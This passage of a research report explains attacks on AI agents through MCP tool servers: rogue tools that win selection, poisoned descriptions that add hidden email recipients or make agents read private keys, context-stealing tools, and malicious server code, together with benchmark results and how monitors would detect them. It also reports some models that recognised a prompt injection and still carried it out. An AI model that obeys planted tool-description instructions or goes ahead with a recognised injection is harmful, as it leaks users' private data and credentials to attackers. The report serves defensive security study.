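Dai and colleagues built their main benchmark, TSABench, from 144 tools on real MCP servers. With ten tools in the list, including the rogue one and the tool it imitates, TSA got the agent to choose the rogue tool for 88.65 per cent of requests. With 20 tools, the rate was 80.14 per cent.

Users often have several tools that can do the same job, so Dai and colleagues also varied the number of suitable rivals and the number of rogue tools. The results fit a simple model in which each rogue tool is always about 7.8 times as likely to be chosen as each legitimate one. That ratio comes from the 88.65 per cent win rate against one rival. The last column shows the model's predictions, ignoring choices of unrelated tools.

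| Rogue tools | Suitable legitimate tools | Measured success | Predicted from fixed odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88.65% | (starting point) |
| 1 | 2 | 79.14% | 80% |
| 1 | 3 | 75.88% | 72% |
| 2 | 1 | 92.13% | 94% |
| 3 | 1 | 95.03% | 96% |

Each added tool, whether legitimate or rogue, takes a small share of requests from the other side. A user who has one legitimate weather tool and one rogue one therefore gains only limited protection by installing two more legitimate tools. The three legitimate tools would receive three quarters of requests if the model chose at random, but they receive at most a quarter. The attacker can also add copies of the rogue tool to the same server at no cost.

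Competing attackers would also take requests from each other. When the agent saw the original description and the rewrites from all five attacks compared, it chose TSA's rewrite 50.4 per cent of the time, about three times an even share.

### Comparing the success rates

The headline figures for these attacks measure different things.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | Reported success | What counts as a success |
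|---|---|---|---|
| Name collision (MSB) | Target's name | 14.62%, average of ten models | Agent also takes a harmful step |
| Preference manipulation (MSB) | Target's description | 30–42.5%, averages of ten models | Agent also takes a harmful step |
| False deprecation claim (MCPXKIT) | Target's name and function | 80–100% on four tools | Agent uses the tool or gives the intended result |
| AMA | Agent's field and usual tools | 81–95% on four models | Agent calls the tool |
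| AMA, no knowledge of the field | Neither | 23–83% on four models | Agent calls the tool |
| ToolHijacker | Kind of task | 96.43% (199 tools) and 85.14% (9,650 tools) on GPT-4o | Model names the tool as its one choice |
| TSA | Description of the tool it imitates | 88.65% (10 tools) and 80.14% (20 tools) on Llama-3.3-70B | Agent picks the tool instead of the one it imitates |

AMA's criterion for success is easier to meet than TSA's. In Mo and colleagues' tests of AMA, the agent works through tasks with several steps, and a call to the attacker's tool counts as a success even if the agent also calls a legitimate one. In TSA's tests, the agent must choose a single tool, so the attacker succeeds only if the agent chooses its tool over all the others.

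This helps to explain why the older attacks did worse when Dai and colleagues reran them. They kept AMA's code and settings but aimed the attack at one particular tool at a time. On Llama-3.3-70B, AMA's success rate fell from about 95 per cent in its own paper to 73 per cent on TSABench and 54 per cent on MetaTool, the library of 199 tools that Shi and colleagues also used.

ToolHijacker's success rate was 99.71 per cent in Shi and colleagues' tests but 82.97 per cent in Dai and colleagues', although both used the same model and took their tools from MetaTool. The length of the tool list is not the main cause, because when Dai and colleagues cut their list from ten tools to five, the number Shi and colleagues used, the rate rose only to 84.39 per cent. The choice of tasks may matter more. Shi and colleagues designed seven tasks and wrote 100 requests for each, while Dai and colleagues covered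 many more tools with a few test requests each. Dai and colleagues also used a different system prompt, taken from a working MCP client, and left out the search step, so the half of ToolHijacker's description written for that step served no purpose.

GAPMA's result for a time-telling tool changed in the other direction. Dai and colleagues report that GPT never chose the manipulated tool in the original results, but GPT-4o chose it in 90 per cent of trials in their re-run. For a search tool, the rate fell from 100 to 60 per cent. The re-run used ten requests per tool and replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was no longer available, with Claude Sonnet 4. These large swings suggest that GAPMA's success depends heavily on the tool, the model and perhaps the particular rewrite.

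A fourth attack in the comparison is a stripped-down version of an earlier one, which hid harmful instructions in a tool's description behind a tag marking them as important. Dai and colleagues kept the tag but removed the instructions, to test whether the tag alone would lead the model to choose the tool. Its low score of 48 per cent on TSABench therefore does not measure how well the original attack works.

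The re-runs test all the attacks on the same tools and models, which the original papers could not do. But the team that ran them was also presenting a rival method, and it chose the benchmark and the setting. TSA led ToolHijacker by 13 points on TSABench and 5 on MetaTool, and an independent comparison might find a different gap.

### What stands between these tests and a real user

Every test begins with the rogue tool already connected. For a real user, the formula needs a third factor, the probability that the user installs the server. If 1 per cent of users install the weather server in the earlier example, and the agent chooses its tool for 720 of every 1,000 weather requests from those users, the tool receives about 7 of every 1,000 weather requests across all users. The low installation rate does not reduce the risk to people who install the server, and a success rate of 90 per cent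 applies to them rather than to the average user.

The figures also measure only what the model chose, not how a person would respond to the approval prompt. They come from experiments, so they show that selection attacks work on test agents but are not evidence that criminals have used one against real users. For ethical reasons, Dai and colleagues published a harmless version of their server on an MCP platform instead of carrying out a real attack. They tested it in Cline, simulating the user themselves, and the agent chose their tool every time.

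Attacks on large tool collections have been only partly tested. ToolHijacker's library of 9,650 tools is realistic for a host with a search function, but TSA was tested without a search step and with at most 20 tools, fewer than some single servers offer. TSA's descriptions stay close to those of real tools, so a search would probably shortlist them, though nobody has measured how often. Long lists also cause mistakes when there is no attack. With 40 tools, Llama-3.3-70B picked the right one in only 62.5 per cent of such cases, so a lower attack success rate in a long list may partly reflect the model's ordinary errors rather than resistance to the attack.

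Most of the models attacked in these tests are old. The strongest were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for ToolHijacker, and GPT-5 for TSA. The most recent is Qwen3.8-27B, a small model from a series released in August 2026, which chose TSA's tool in 75.18 per cent of cases on both benchmarks. This was the lowest rate of the five models on TSABench, but GPT-5, from 2025, had the highest, so newer or larger models were not consistently more resistant. None of the tests covers a flagship model from 2026.

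## How one tool's description changes the use of another tool

The selection attacks described so far succeed only if the agent calls the attacker's tool. Tool shadowing works even if the agent never calls the rogue tool, because the tool's description only has to be in the model's context. The trusted tool's code and description stay the same.

### An extra recipient

*How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* (2026), an article by the security company CrowdStrike, gives an example with two tools. One sends emails, and its users have reviewed it thoroughly. The other calculates metrics and comes from an attacker. Its description includes an instruction to send a blind copy of any reported results to the attacker's email address, supposedly for tracking.

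Suppose a user asks the agent to email this month's sales figures to a colleague. The model reads the request and both descriptions, and correctly picks the email tool. It fills in the colleague's address, the subject and the text. Because of the sentence in the other tool's description, it also puts the attacker's address in the BCC field. The host passes the call to the email server, which delivers the message to both people. The colleague can't see the second recipient, and the user gets the usual confirmation.

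The rogue server never receives a tool call. It supplied its tool list when the host connected, and the sales figures reach the attacker by email. The attack therefore does not break the protocol's principle that servers should not see into one another, so the principle does not protect the user.

CrowdStrike's example is only an illustration and names no victim. However, the April blog post *mcp tool poisoning* (2025) reports the same effect in a working agent, where text in one tool's description changed how the model used an unrelated email tool. The post attributes this to most clients joining all tool descriptions into a single prompt.

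Even with tool search, the metrics description can still enter the context. For example, if a user asks the agent to calculate the figures and then email them, the host may load both tools.

### Unneeded calls and changed arguments

In the email example, the agent calls the tool the user wanted but changes an argument. Shadowing can also make the agent call a trusted tool that the task does not need. For instance, when a user asks for a new document, the agent might first read a private key file because another tool's description presents this as a security check.

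A careful user might question an unneeded call, but a changed argument is harder to notice because the agent still calls the expected tools in the expected order and only one value is wrong. A changed argument can also cause harm in a single call. An email with an extra recipient delivers the data immediately, whereas reading a key file only brings the key into the model's context, and the attacker still needs another call to send it out.

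The threat catalogues *MCP-38* (2026) and *MCP-DPT* (2026) use "tool shadowing" for a different attack, imitating a trusted tool's name or description so that the agent chooses the imitation. *MCP-DPT* lists secret changes to parameters as a separate attack.

### The test on working hosts

Li and Gao also tested whether one tool's description could change an argument passed to another tool, using the same hosts, models and number of runs as in their other experiments. Their rogue tool added two numbers, but its description gave a false recipient for a separate email tool. When the user asked the agent to send an email, the model used the attacker's address instead of the one the user had given. The attack did not need a flaw in any tool's code.

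The attack worked in most settings on Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. Li and Gao report one failure, with GPT-4o in Windsurf. Only Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the call, displaying a message that the request appeared to violate its usage policy. In other cases it displayed this message but made the call anyway.

By default, all the hosts except Cline show only a short summary of each call, so the user sees that the email has gone out but not who received it. Some hosts let users choose which tools can run without confirmation, but this doesn't solve the problem. A cautious user might allow it for the trusted email tool but not for the metrics tool, and the altered email would still go out unconfirmed.

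### MCPTox

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of shadowing on a larger scale. They took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers, had language models draft user requests and poisoned tools, and checked every case by hand. The paper reports 1,348 cases in total, but its breakdown by type adds up to 1,497. They tested 16 models, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 20 agents.

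In each case, the researchers put the poisoned tool into the model's prompt next to all the tools of one real server. They then gave the model an ordinary request and recorded its tool calls and arguments. An attack succeeded only if the model used a trusted tool to do what the attacker wanted. A call to the poisoned tool counted as a failure because it would be easier to notice. The rates exclude invalid outputs.

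| What the user asks for | What the attacker wants the agent to do | Cases | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something the rogue tool claims to offer, such as the time | Call a trusted tool that the task does not need | 224 | 36.7% |
| Something a trusted tool offers, such as creating a file | Call a different trusted tool that the task does not need | 548 | 26.7% |
| Something a trusted tool offers, such as sending an email | Call that tool with a changed argument | 725 | 46.7% |

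Attacks that changed a tool call's arguments succeeded most often. Wang and colleagues suggest that models are less likely to detect these attacks because the call still matches the user's request. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable model overall, with an attack success rate of 72.8 per cent.

Models rarely refused, and the highest refusal rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, was below 3 per cent. Most failures occurred because the model ignored the instruction, and in 18.9 per cent of failures the model called the poisoned tool directly. Wang and colleagues argue that safety training teaches models to recognise harmful content, whereas the instructions in these attacks describe an ordinary use of a legitimate tool.

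Making the instruction more emphatic helped the attack little on average and sometimes made it less effective. When the researchers marked the instruction as important, the attack's success rate at changing arguments on Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 47.7 to 6.4 per cent.

Success rates for instructions hidden in a tool's results do not carry over to tool descriptions. MCPTox moved such instructions from an older benchmark, InjecAgent, into tool descriptions. The instructions worked in 0.1 per cent of cases on Qwen3-8B with reasoning, compared with 41.8 per cent for MCPTox's own descriptions. One likely reason is that a result is the newest text in the context when the model reads it, while a description is one of many and may have nothing to do with the current request.

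MCPTox records the tool calls a model requests but does not carry them out. The model also sees every tool, so the rates may be lower on hosts that load only a shortlist.

### Are more capable models easier to manipulate?

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more susceptible, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. The clearest evidence comes from the four Qwen3 models tested both with and without reasoning. The attack's average success rate against them was 15 per cent without reasoning and about 45 per cent with it. The rate did not rise steadily with model size. With reasoning on, it was 41.8 per cent for the model with 8 billion parameters, 27.1 per cent for 14 billion, 58.5 per cent for 32 billion and 50.6 per cent for 235 billion.

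*When the Manual Lies* (2026), another benchmark of poisoned descriptions, calls this link the "Paradox of Capability". The five most capable models in its tests carried out the malicious instruction in over 89 per cent of cases, and GPT-4o did so nearly every time. Qwen3-32B sometimes failed to carry it out because it couldn't follow multi-step instructions. But in Li and Gao's tests of poisoned descriptions, GPT-4o was the most cautious of the three models and often ignored the instructions. A model's ranking therefore depends on the attack and the host as well as its ability.

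Newer models are not consistently more or less vulnerable than older ones. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in July 2026, using 12 setups for building agents and tools that actually ran. An attack usually counted as successful if the agent read a planted file, made a call that contained a planted secret or the attacker's address, or contacted the attacker's test server. The success rate ranged from 0.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7 per cent for Amazon Nova Pro. Attacks succeeded less often on Anthropic's newer models than on its older ones, but more often on the newer models from Mistral and DeepSeek.

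| Provider | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 14.5% | Claude Sonnet 5: 1.9% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2: 21.6% | Mistral Large 3: 43.7% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1: 3.6% | DeepSeek-V3.2: 44.0% |

Shaikh and Montaruli think the effort each provider puts into safety training matters more than a model's size or age. They acknowledge that their scenarios come from published techniques, so some models' training may have included similar attacks. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 70.9 per cent in MCPTox shows how much results depend on the test.

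These rates cover tool poisoning in general. In about half of the successful attacks, the agent put the attacker's address into a call to a tool on the attacker's own server, and in about a third it contacted the attacker through a trusted web tool. The scenario that Shaikh and Montaruli class as shadowing succeeded in 13.9 per cent of trials, and the one aimed at tool arguments succeeded in 51.9 per cent. MCPTox found a gap in the same direction, but each of these two percentages appears to come from a single scenario.

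*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) also reports mixed results across model generations. It measures how often agents call a malicious tool, so its results bear on capability rather than on shadowing itself. Of five attacks that relied on the wording of descriptions, three were less successful on average against the newer models, one was equally successful, and one never worked on any model. The success rate of one of these attacks fell from 75 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 38 per cent against Claude Opus 4.6, but that of another rose from 30 to 50 per cent.

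A model can identify an attack and still carry it out. In 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection (an instruction planted by an attacker) but made the call anyway. Li and Gao saw similar behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which identified the instructions as abnormal but concluded that it was better to proceed.

### Automated attacks

*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for descriptions that cause unneeded calls, whereas the descriptions in MCPTox were not refined by trial and error. When a request would normally lead the agent to one trusted tool, the attack tries to make it call a different, more powerful trusted tool instead, without ever calling the attacker's tool or alerting scanners. The attacker can read the trusted server's tool list and publish a server, but cannot see users' requests or the model's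 internal workings.

In the 548 MCPTox cases of this type, the attack success rate ranged from 7.4 per cent for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 84.2 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-3.5-turbo is one of the oldest models, so its result does not fit the argument that more capable models are more vulnerable. However, reasoning again made the Qwen3 models more vulnerable.

It is less clear how much the automation added. Li and colleagues ran each setting only once, and on GPT-3.5-turbo they measured a success rate of 48.2 per cent for MCPTox's original descriptions. The MCPTox paper reports at most 6.8 per cent for the same type of attack on that model.

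*Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAFT, an attack that changes arguments in another way. GRAFT alters the description of the same tool that the agent calls, so it combines a selection attack with argument manipulation. The agent must choose the attacker's tool over harmless alternatives and then call it with a value the attacker picked. For example, a user asks for a summary of a project report, and the agent tells the file-reading tool to open a private key file instead. The tool's code and parameters can stay unchanged because the tool opens whatever file the agent requests.

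The attacker in this case knows what the tool does and which arguments it takes, can publish a close imitation of a trusted tool, and can test descriptions on a model. The attacker does not know the real requests and cannot change them or the host's instructions to the model.

Dai and colleagues report an average success rate of 95.32 per cent on MSB, the benchmark with working tools, but their results for the six models average 93.8 per cent. For those results, they counted an attack as successful only if the agent called the tool with the attacker's value and none of five scanners flagged the description. The percentages suggest that they used only 16 MSB tasks, so one task would change a model's rate by about 6 points.

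On MCPTox, the average was 63.8 per cent. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to the requests, which state the value in MCPTox, such as the exact path of a file, but leave it open in MSB. Scanners also account for part of the difference. With Qwen3.8-27B, GRAFT succeeded in 88 per cent of MCPTox trials before the scanners were applied and 72 per cent after. If models do keep the values users state, the extra recipient in the metrics example may be easy to add, because few users mention blind copies.

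### What an investigator finds

Suppose the company in the metrics example learns weeks later that its sales figures have leaked. The log of tool calls lists the email tool but not the metrics tool, because the agent never called the metrics tool. Nothing looks wrong if the log contains only tool names and times, but if it also contains the arguments, an investigator can compare them with the user's request and find the extra address.

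The address alone does not show who put it there. The user might have asked for it, an attacker might have taken over the email server, or the agent might have picked it up from a web page. Investigators would probably suspect the email tool first, but a review of its code would find nothing. An unneeded call does appear in the log as an unexpected step, but the entry lists only a trusted tool.

To find the cause, the investigator needs the text that was in the model's context at the time, including the descriptions of tools the agent never called. Downloading the tool list again may not help, because the attacker can replace the description with a harmless one after the theft. If the original context was saved, searching it for the address would turn up the metrics tool's description. The instruction behind an unneeded call may be harder to find, because it need not contain anything as distinctive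 as an address.

CrowdStrike recommends recording which tools an agent considered and why. Such a record could still omit the metrics tool, because its description can influence the email even if the agent never considers calling it. A saved context shows every text that could have influenced the email, but not which one did. Some researchers try to identify it by measuring the model's attention to each part of its context.

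## Why a correct answer can hide where the data went

A rogue tool can take data directly when the agent calls it. Its provider has good reason to make it work well, because a wrong answer might lead the user to look into the call, while a correct one gives them no reason to.

### The invoice check

In June 2026, Microsoft published an attack pattern, with a finance department as the example. A team there has built an agent that answers analysts' questions about suppliers. The agent has a database of approved suppliers, a connection to Outlook, and a third-party server that checks suppliers' bank details against an outside reference database. The head of the service reviewed and approved the third-party server, but nobody did a separate security review.

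A developer then updates the server. The tool's name and the summary shown to users stay the same, but the tool's description now contains hidden instructions. The instructions tell the agent to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach that summary to the call as an extra parameter, supposedly to help detect fraud. If the host does not require new approval when a description changes, the new text takes effect immediately.

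An analyst now asks a routine question about one supplier. The agent has the analyst's permissions, so it can read the invoices. It sends the summary to the server along with the bank details. The server replies that the details are valid and passes the summary to an address the attacker controls. The analyst sees nothing unusual in the answer. Microsoft warns that default settings may not raise an alert, because the tool was approved, the analyst's permissions covered the database query and the server was on the list of permitted destinations.

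Microsoft writes that such techniques were "observed in 2026" against a growing range of company agents, but it names no victims and gives no cases or counts. The post also recommends Microsoft's own security products at each stage of the attack. It explains well how the attack would work but is weak evidence of how often such attacks happen.

### The sum and the private key

Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, published a simpler version more than a year earlier in *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025). Its example is a tool that adds two numbers and has a third parameter, a text field for a side note. The tool's description contains instructions for the agent to read two files on the user's machine and put their contents in that field. One file lists the user's tool servers and often holds the credentials for them. The other is a private key, which can let whoever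 holds it log in to other machines as the user.

Invariant Labs tried the tool in Cursor, a coding agent. The agent read the files, passed on their contents and returned the right sum. The tool's description also included an instruction to explain how addition works, so the user saw a reply about arithmetic. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but even the expanded view of the confirmation dialog hid the key.

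The tool's published code adds the two numbers and ignores the side note. It doesn't store or send anything, and a reviewer would find only an unused parameter. But if the server is remote, the attacker has the key as soon as the call arrives, because whoever runs a server can record every call it receives.

### What a check of the answer can establish

Suppose an honest tool receives the arguments x and returns the result f(x). A rogue tool also returns f(x) but keeps a copy of x. A check that uses only the request and the result gets the same pair, (x, f(x)), from both tools, so it cannot distinguish them.

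If such a check flags 2 per cent of calls to the honest weather tool, it will also flag 2 per cent of the same calls to the rogue one, so an alarm is no evidence that the tool is rogue. Making more test calls doesn't help, and neither does comparing the forecasts with those of a trusted service. User ratings and success rates on test tasks have the same weakness, since they measure only whether the tool works.

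This reasoning holds only if both tools receive the same inputs and the check covers only the request and the result. The invoice and addition tools don't meet the first condition, so a check that reads their inputs could detect thirty invoices sent for a question about one supplier, or a private key sent with numbers to add. Other differences between the tools lie outside the request and the result, and who can see them varies.

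| What may differ | How | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The call goes to the attacker's server instead of a trusted one, or the server passes the data on | The host knows which server it called. Only the operator of a remote server can readily see where the data goes next |
| Arguments | The call carries data that the task did not need | The host, and the user if the approval prompt shows the arguments in full |
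| Timing | Saving or forwarding a copy may delay the answer | The host can time the reply, but a server can make the copy after replying |
| Storage on the server | The server keeps the arguments | Whoever administers the user's machine, if the server is local; otherwise its operator |

Knowing which server received the data is less informative than it may seem. In the invoice case, the data goes to the server the company approved and is then forwarded from the provider's machines.

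Storage doesn't prove bad intent either. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) analysed 10,655 MCP servers and found code that could leak private information in 1,317 of them, or 12.4 per cent. It describes two kinds of leak, one of which is storing such information locally in plain text. Many of these servers' developers were probably careless rather than malicious. An investigator who found a user's data in a server's log would still have to establish why it was there.

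### Data the task needs and data it does not

A weather tool needs a location. If a selection attack gets the agent to call a rogue weather tool, the location goes to the wrong provider. The arguments are the same ones an honest tool would have received, so they don't look odd, and a filter that removes unneeded data wouldn't remove the location.

The same is true of part of the invoice case, because the third-party server cannot check a supplier's bank details without receiving them. Even without the poisoned description, a dishonest provider could gradually assemble a list of the company's suppliers and their account numbers. *MCP-38* includes this kind of accumulation in its catalogue of threats, describing small pieces of data that are harmless alone but sensitive in combination. A weather tool that the agent calls every morning could similarly build a record of the user's travels.

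Extra data, such as the invoice summary or the private key, does leave a trace in the arguments, but it is hard to recognise as a sign of an attack because agents also send unneeded data to honest tools. *ToolMinimize* (2026) gave commercial models 20 realistic tasks and found at least one unnecessary sensitive item in 81 to 88 per cent of their tool calls. GPT-4o did best when instructed to protect privacy, but more than a third of its calls still contained such an item. The sample of tasks was small, and the paper uses the measurements to motivate its own program for trimming tool calls. Still, the problem is not confined to attacks. *AgentRaft* (2026) uses the term "data over-exposure" for cases where an agent fetches private information with one tool and passes more of it to an outside recipient than the user intended.

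A rule that flags every call containing unneeded data would therefore be of little use. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, of which 10 go to a rogue tool and all 10 contain unneeded data. If 81 per cent of the other 990 do too, the rule raises about 812 alarms, and only about one in 81 is real. The amount and kind of data are better clues. An unneeded phone number is probably an ordinary mistake, but a private key sent to a calculator is more suspicious because a calculator has no use for one.

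### Asking for the whole conversation

The selection attacks in earlier sections mostly aim to get a tool called, whatever the call contains. In *ContextLeak* (August 2026), Jia, Wang and colleagues point out that stealing an agent's context takes three steps. The agent must choose the tool and put the context into the arguments, and the tool's code must then send the arguments to the attacker. The ContextLeak attack is designed to achieve the first two steps together.

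The attacker in this test knows which agent product the victim uses and can run a copy of it. The attacker does not know the user's request, conversation or other tools, and does not need to know which model the agent uses. Jia and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write names and descriptions for the rogue tool. For training, they used 800 simulated users in ten fields, including health, finance and travel. Each user had a request, three rounds of earlier conversation, and three to five honest tools.

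During training, a description scored 0 if the agent did not choose the tool. If the agent chose it, the description scored 1, plus up to 1 more depending on how completely the arguments reproduced the text the attacker wanted. A description that got the tool chosen but obtained little data therefore earned only about half the possible score.

For the evaluation, the researchers measured the match between the arguments A and the user's text C as

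1 − Lev(A, C) / max(|A|, |C|)

where |A| and |C| are the lengths of the two texts in tokens, and Lev is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. If C has 100 tokens and the agent passes on the first 80 unchanged, 20 are missing and the match is 0.8.

The table shows results for 200 new simulated users whose agents also ran on Qwen3-8B. The last column covers only cases where the agent chose the rogue tool.

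| What the attacker wanted | Agent chose the rogue tool | How much it obtained |
|---|---|---|
| The user's current request | 92% | Match of 0.99 |
| The earlier conversation | 89% | Match of 0.85 |
| The list of the user's tools | 86% | 65% of the tools |

Six other models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, chose the tool in 56 to 85 per cent of cases. When they did, the match for the user's request was at least 0.91.

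Jia and colleagues also reran older selection attacks in this setting. In the trials that targeted the tool list, agents chose ToolHijacker's tool 69 per cent of the time but disclosed only 29 per cent of the listed tools to it. AMA did worse: in the conversation trials, agents chose its tool 27 per cent of the time, with a match of 0.07. Neither attack was designed to control the arguments, and Jia and colleagues adapted both themselves, so the exact gaps deserve some caution. The results still suggest that a high selection rate is a poor guide to how much data an attacker obtains.

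The attack was much weaker on a working product. Jia and colleagues placed the rogue tool in sets of 20 tools connected to Claude Code, which was running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. This time they had developed the descriptions against Qwen3.5-9B and aimed them at the agent's memory of earlier exchanges. Claude Code chose the rogue tool in 22 of 100 trials, and the average match in those trials was 0.77.

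Four detectors, one built for MCP, checked 200 of the descriptions and missed 97 to 100 per cent of them, while flagging at most 2 per cent of honest ones. Jia and colleagues attribute the misses to the wording, which contains no explicit command and says the tool needs full information to work properly, much as an honest description might. They suggest that agents could check arguments for sensitive context before calling a tool, but acknowledge that honest tools often need context too.

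ContextLeak does not show that the theft would go unnoticed. The tests assumed that the user had installed the rogue tool, whose code was a harmless placeholder. In most trials, the agent called only the rogue tool, so the user's task may not have been completed.

### Finishing the task first

Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Log-To-Leak*, tested an attack in which the agent completes the user's task with the ordinary tools and then also calls a logging tool on the attacker's server. This call is meant to send the user's request, the name of the last server the agent used, that server's response and the answer the user is about to see.

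The experiments tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 555 tasks across five servers, including those for GitHub and PayPal. The researchers recorded leaks and completed tasks separately. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the logging tool after its last legitimate call and before answering. This happened in 62.64 to 100 per cent of runs in the 18 combinations of model and server where the tools worked. In 16 of those combinations, the attack changed the share of completed tasks by no more than 6.63 percentage points.

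Someone who checked only whether tasks were completed would have found little wrong with most of these agents. But the attack adds a tool call, which the host can see and refuse. Hu and colleagues note that their measurements do not show whether a user would overlook that call.

### Copies made by the tool's own code

If the task already gives the tool the data the attacker wants, the attacker doesn't need an extra call or parameter. A few lines in the tool's code can copy the ordinary arguments. In February 2026, Hu, Jia and colleagues studied such code in *MalTool* and defined 13 harmful behaviours, including sending data out, deleting files and taking over the user's processor.

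Coding models wrote the malicious functions. A checking program ran each one in a closed test environment and accepted it only if it did the intended harm and differed enough in structure from those already accepted. This produced 1,300 malicious tools, 100 for each behaviour. Despite their safety training, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro all wrote working examples, at an average cost of 1.3 to 3.3 US cents each.

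The researchers then inserted malicious functions into 5,727 real tools from three public catalogues. The code that stole arguments reused values the tool already received, so the tool's parameters did not change. The team picked 130 of the altered tools at random, across all 13 behaviours, and ran them by hand. Every one still did its advertised job and also carried out its malicious behaviour. With no failures in 130 trials, the share of altered tools that would break is probably below 2 or 3 per cent. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the rogue tool in the argument above, which returns f(x) and keeps x.

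The code itself does differ, and scanners can read it if they have access to it. The table gives results for the 441 altered tools that send their arguments to a remote address (VirusTotal examined a sample of 100). The false alarms come from collections of honest tools, and their range covers different kinds of tool, such as search or file management.

| Scanner | Malicious tools missed | False alarms |
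|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 0% |
| Bandit | 17% | 51–82% |
| Semgrep | 63% | 8–27% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 47% | 22–47% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 14% | 0–2% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 66% | 26–59% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that existing scanners have limited effectiveness. That seems fair across all 13 behaviours, but Cisco's scanner did rather well on this one, catching 86 per cent of the tools with few false alarms. It missed 90 per cent of the tools that searched for the user's credentials. Real malicious code may also be harder to spot than these samples, because the researchers' prompt had the coding models name the data-stealing function "exfiltrate_data", which would help any scanner that reads names.

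All these results depend on access to the code, which the provider of a remote server need not show to anyone.

### A real server that copied emails

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, a server that let agents send email through the commercial email service Postmark, was stealing data from real users while still doing its job. Its developer had copied the code from Postmark's official project and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry for JavaScript packages. Koi counted 15 versions that worked as they should. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every email to an address belonging to the developer.

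Postmark confirmed this account and said it had nothing to do with the package. The package is also listed in OSV's public database of harmful packages as *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), based on information from Google's open-source security team. The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version to 17 September.

The scale is much less certain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day. Koi, which sells a product that detects such packages, calls this a guess. Paubox, an email security company, reports a total of 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm, and a download doesn't mean that anyone sent email with it. It is also unclear how long the developer spent building trust. Koi describes a tool that had become part of developers' daily routine,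 but the package first appeared on 15 September, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025). If that date is right, the harmless versions were available for only two days.

Users had installed the server to send email and the agent called it for that purpose, so the attack did not steer the agent's choice of tool. The change was in the server's code rather than in the tool's description. The emails arrived as expected, and a log of the agent's arguments would have looked normal, because the agent passed on only what the task required and the server added the extra recipient afterwards. In CrowdStrike's example of the metrics tool, by contrast, the model itself fills in the attacker's address, so a full log of the call would contain it.

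Two things did give the server away. The package ran on users' own machines, so its code was open to inspection, and Koi's software flagged the change in version 1.0.16. The server also sent the copies as ordinary email, which leaves a record with the email service. A remote server that saved the messages directly would have left neither clue. When Koi contacted the developer, he didn't reply and deleted the package from npm. The package stayed on machines where it was already installed, so Koi and Postmark told users to uninstall it and search their email logs for signs of the copying.

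## What network and endpoint monitors record and what they miss

A company usually can't see inside a remote server, but it keeps records of its own network, computers and accounts. Some of the thefts described so far would stand out in those records, while others involve only events that also happen on a normal working day.

### The invoice case, sensor by sensor

In Microsoft's invoice case, a poisoned tool description makes the agent send a summary of thirty unpaid invoices to an approved server that checks bank details. The table shows what five common sensors would record. It assumes the conditions most favorable to detection, with the agent running on a machine the company monitors. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records processes, file access and connections on a machine and raises alerts. Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects outgoing data for sensitive content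 and can block it.

| Sensor | What it records | Rule that could fire | Why the event looks normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network monitor | An encrypted connection to the bank-details server, with its time and size | New destination or unusually large upload | The company put this address on its list of permitted destinations, and the summary is short |
| EDR | The host's process opening the connection | Unknown program, new shell or access to a key file | The host is an approved program, and the invoices come from a database rather than from files on the machine |
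| DLP | The content of the call, if the software can read it before encryption | Financial data leaving the company | The server needs bank details to do its job, so the company must let some financial data through |
| Identity and access logs | A database query with the analyst's permissions | Access without permission, or to unusually many records | The credentials are valid, and analysts may read invoices |
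| Agent's application log | The question, the tool calls and, in a detailed log, their arguments | New parameter, or a query unrelated to the question | Both tools are approved, and the description gives a reason for the parameter |

The size of the upload is a poor clue. At 100 characters per invoice, the summary comes to about 3 kilobytes, less than most small images.

DLP software and a detailed application log have the best chance of detecting the leak, because they can show the invoices themselves. Microsoft says its Purview DLP product can inspect tool-call parameters and block sensitive data in them. But someone first has to write a rule that lets bank details through to this server and blocks invoices, since a general rule against unneeded data would raise too many alarms.

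Microsoft also suggests recording an agent's normal behaviour in Sentinel, its product for collecting and analysing security logs, and raising an alert when the agent contacts new destinations, sends extra parameters or makes unusual queries. This could work in the invoice case, because the parameter and the query are both new, although the destination is not. It requires detailed records of the tool calls, which the company would have to keep itself because a dishonest provider has no reason to supply honest logs.

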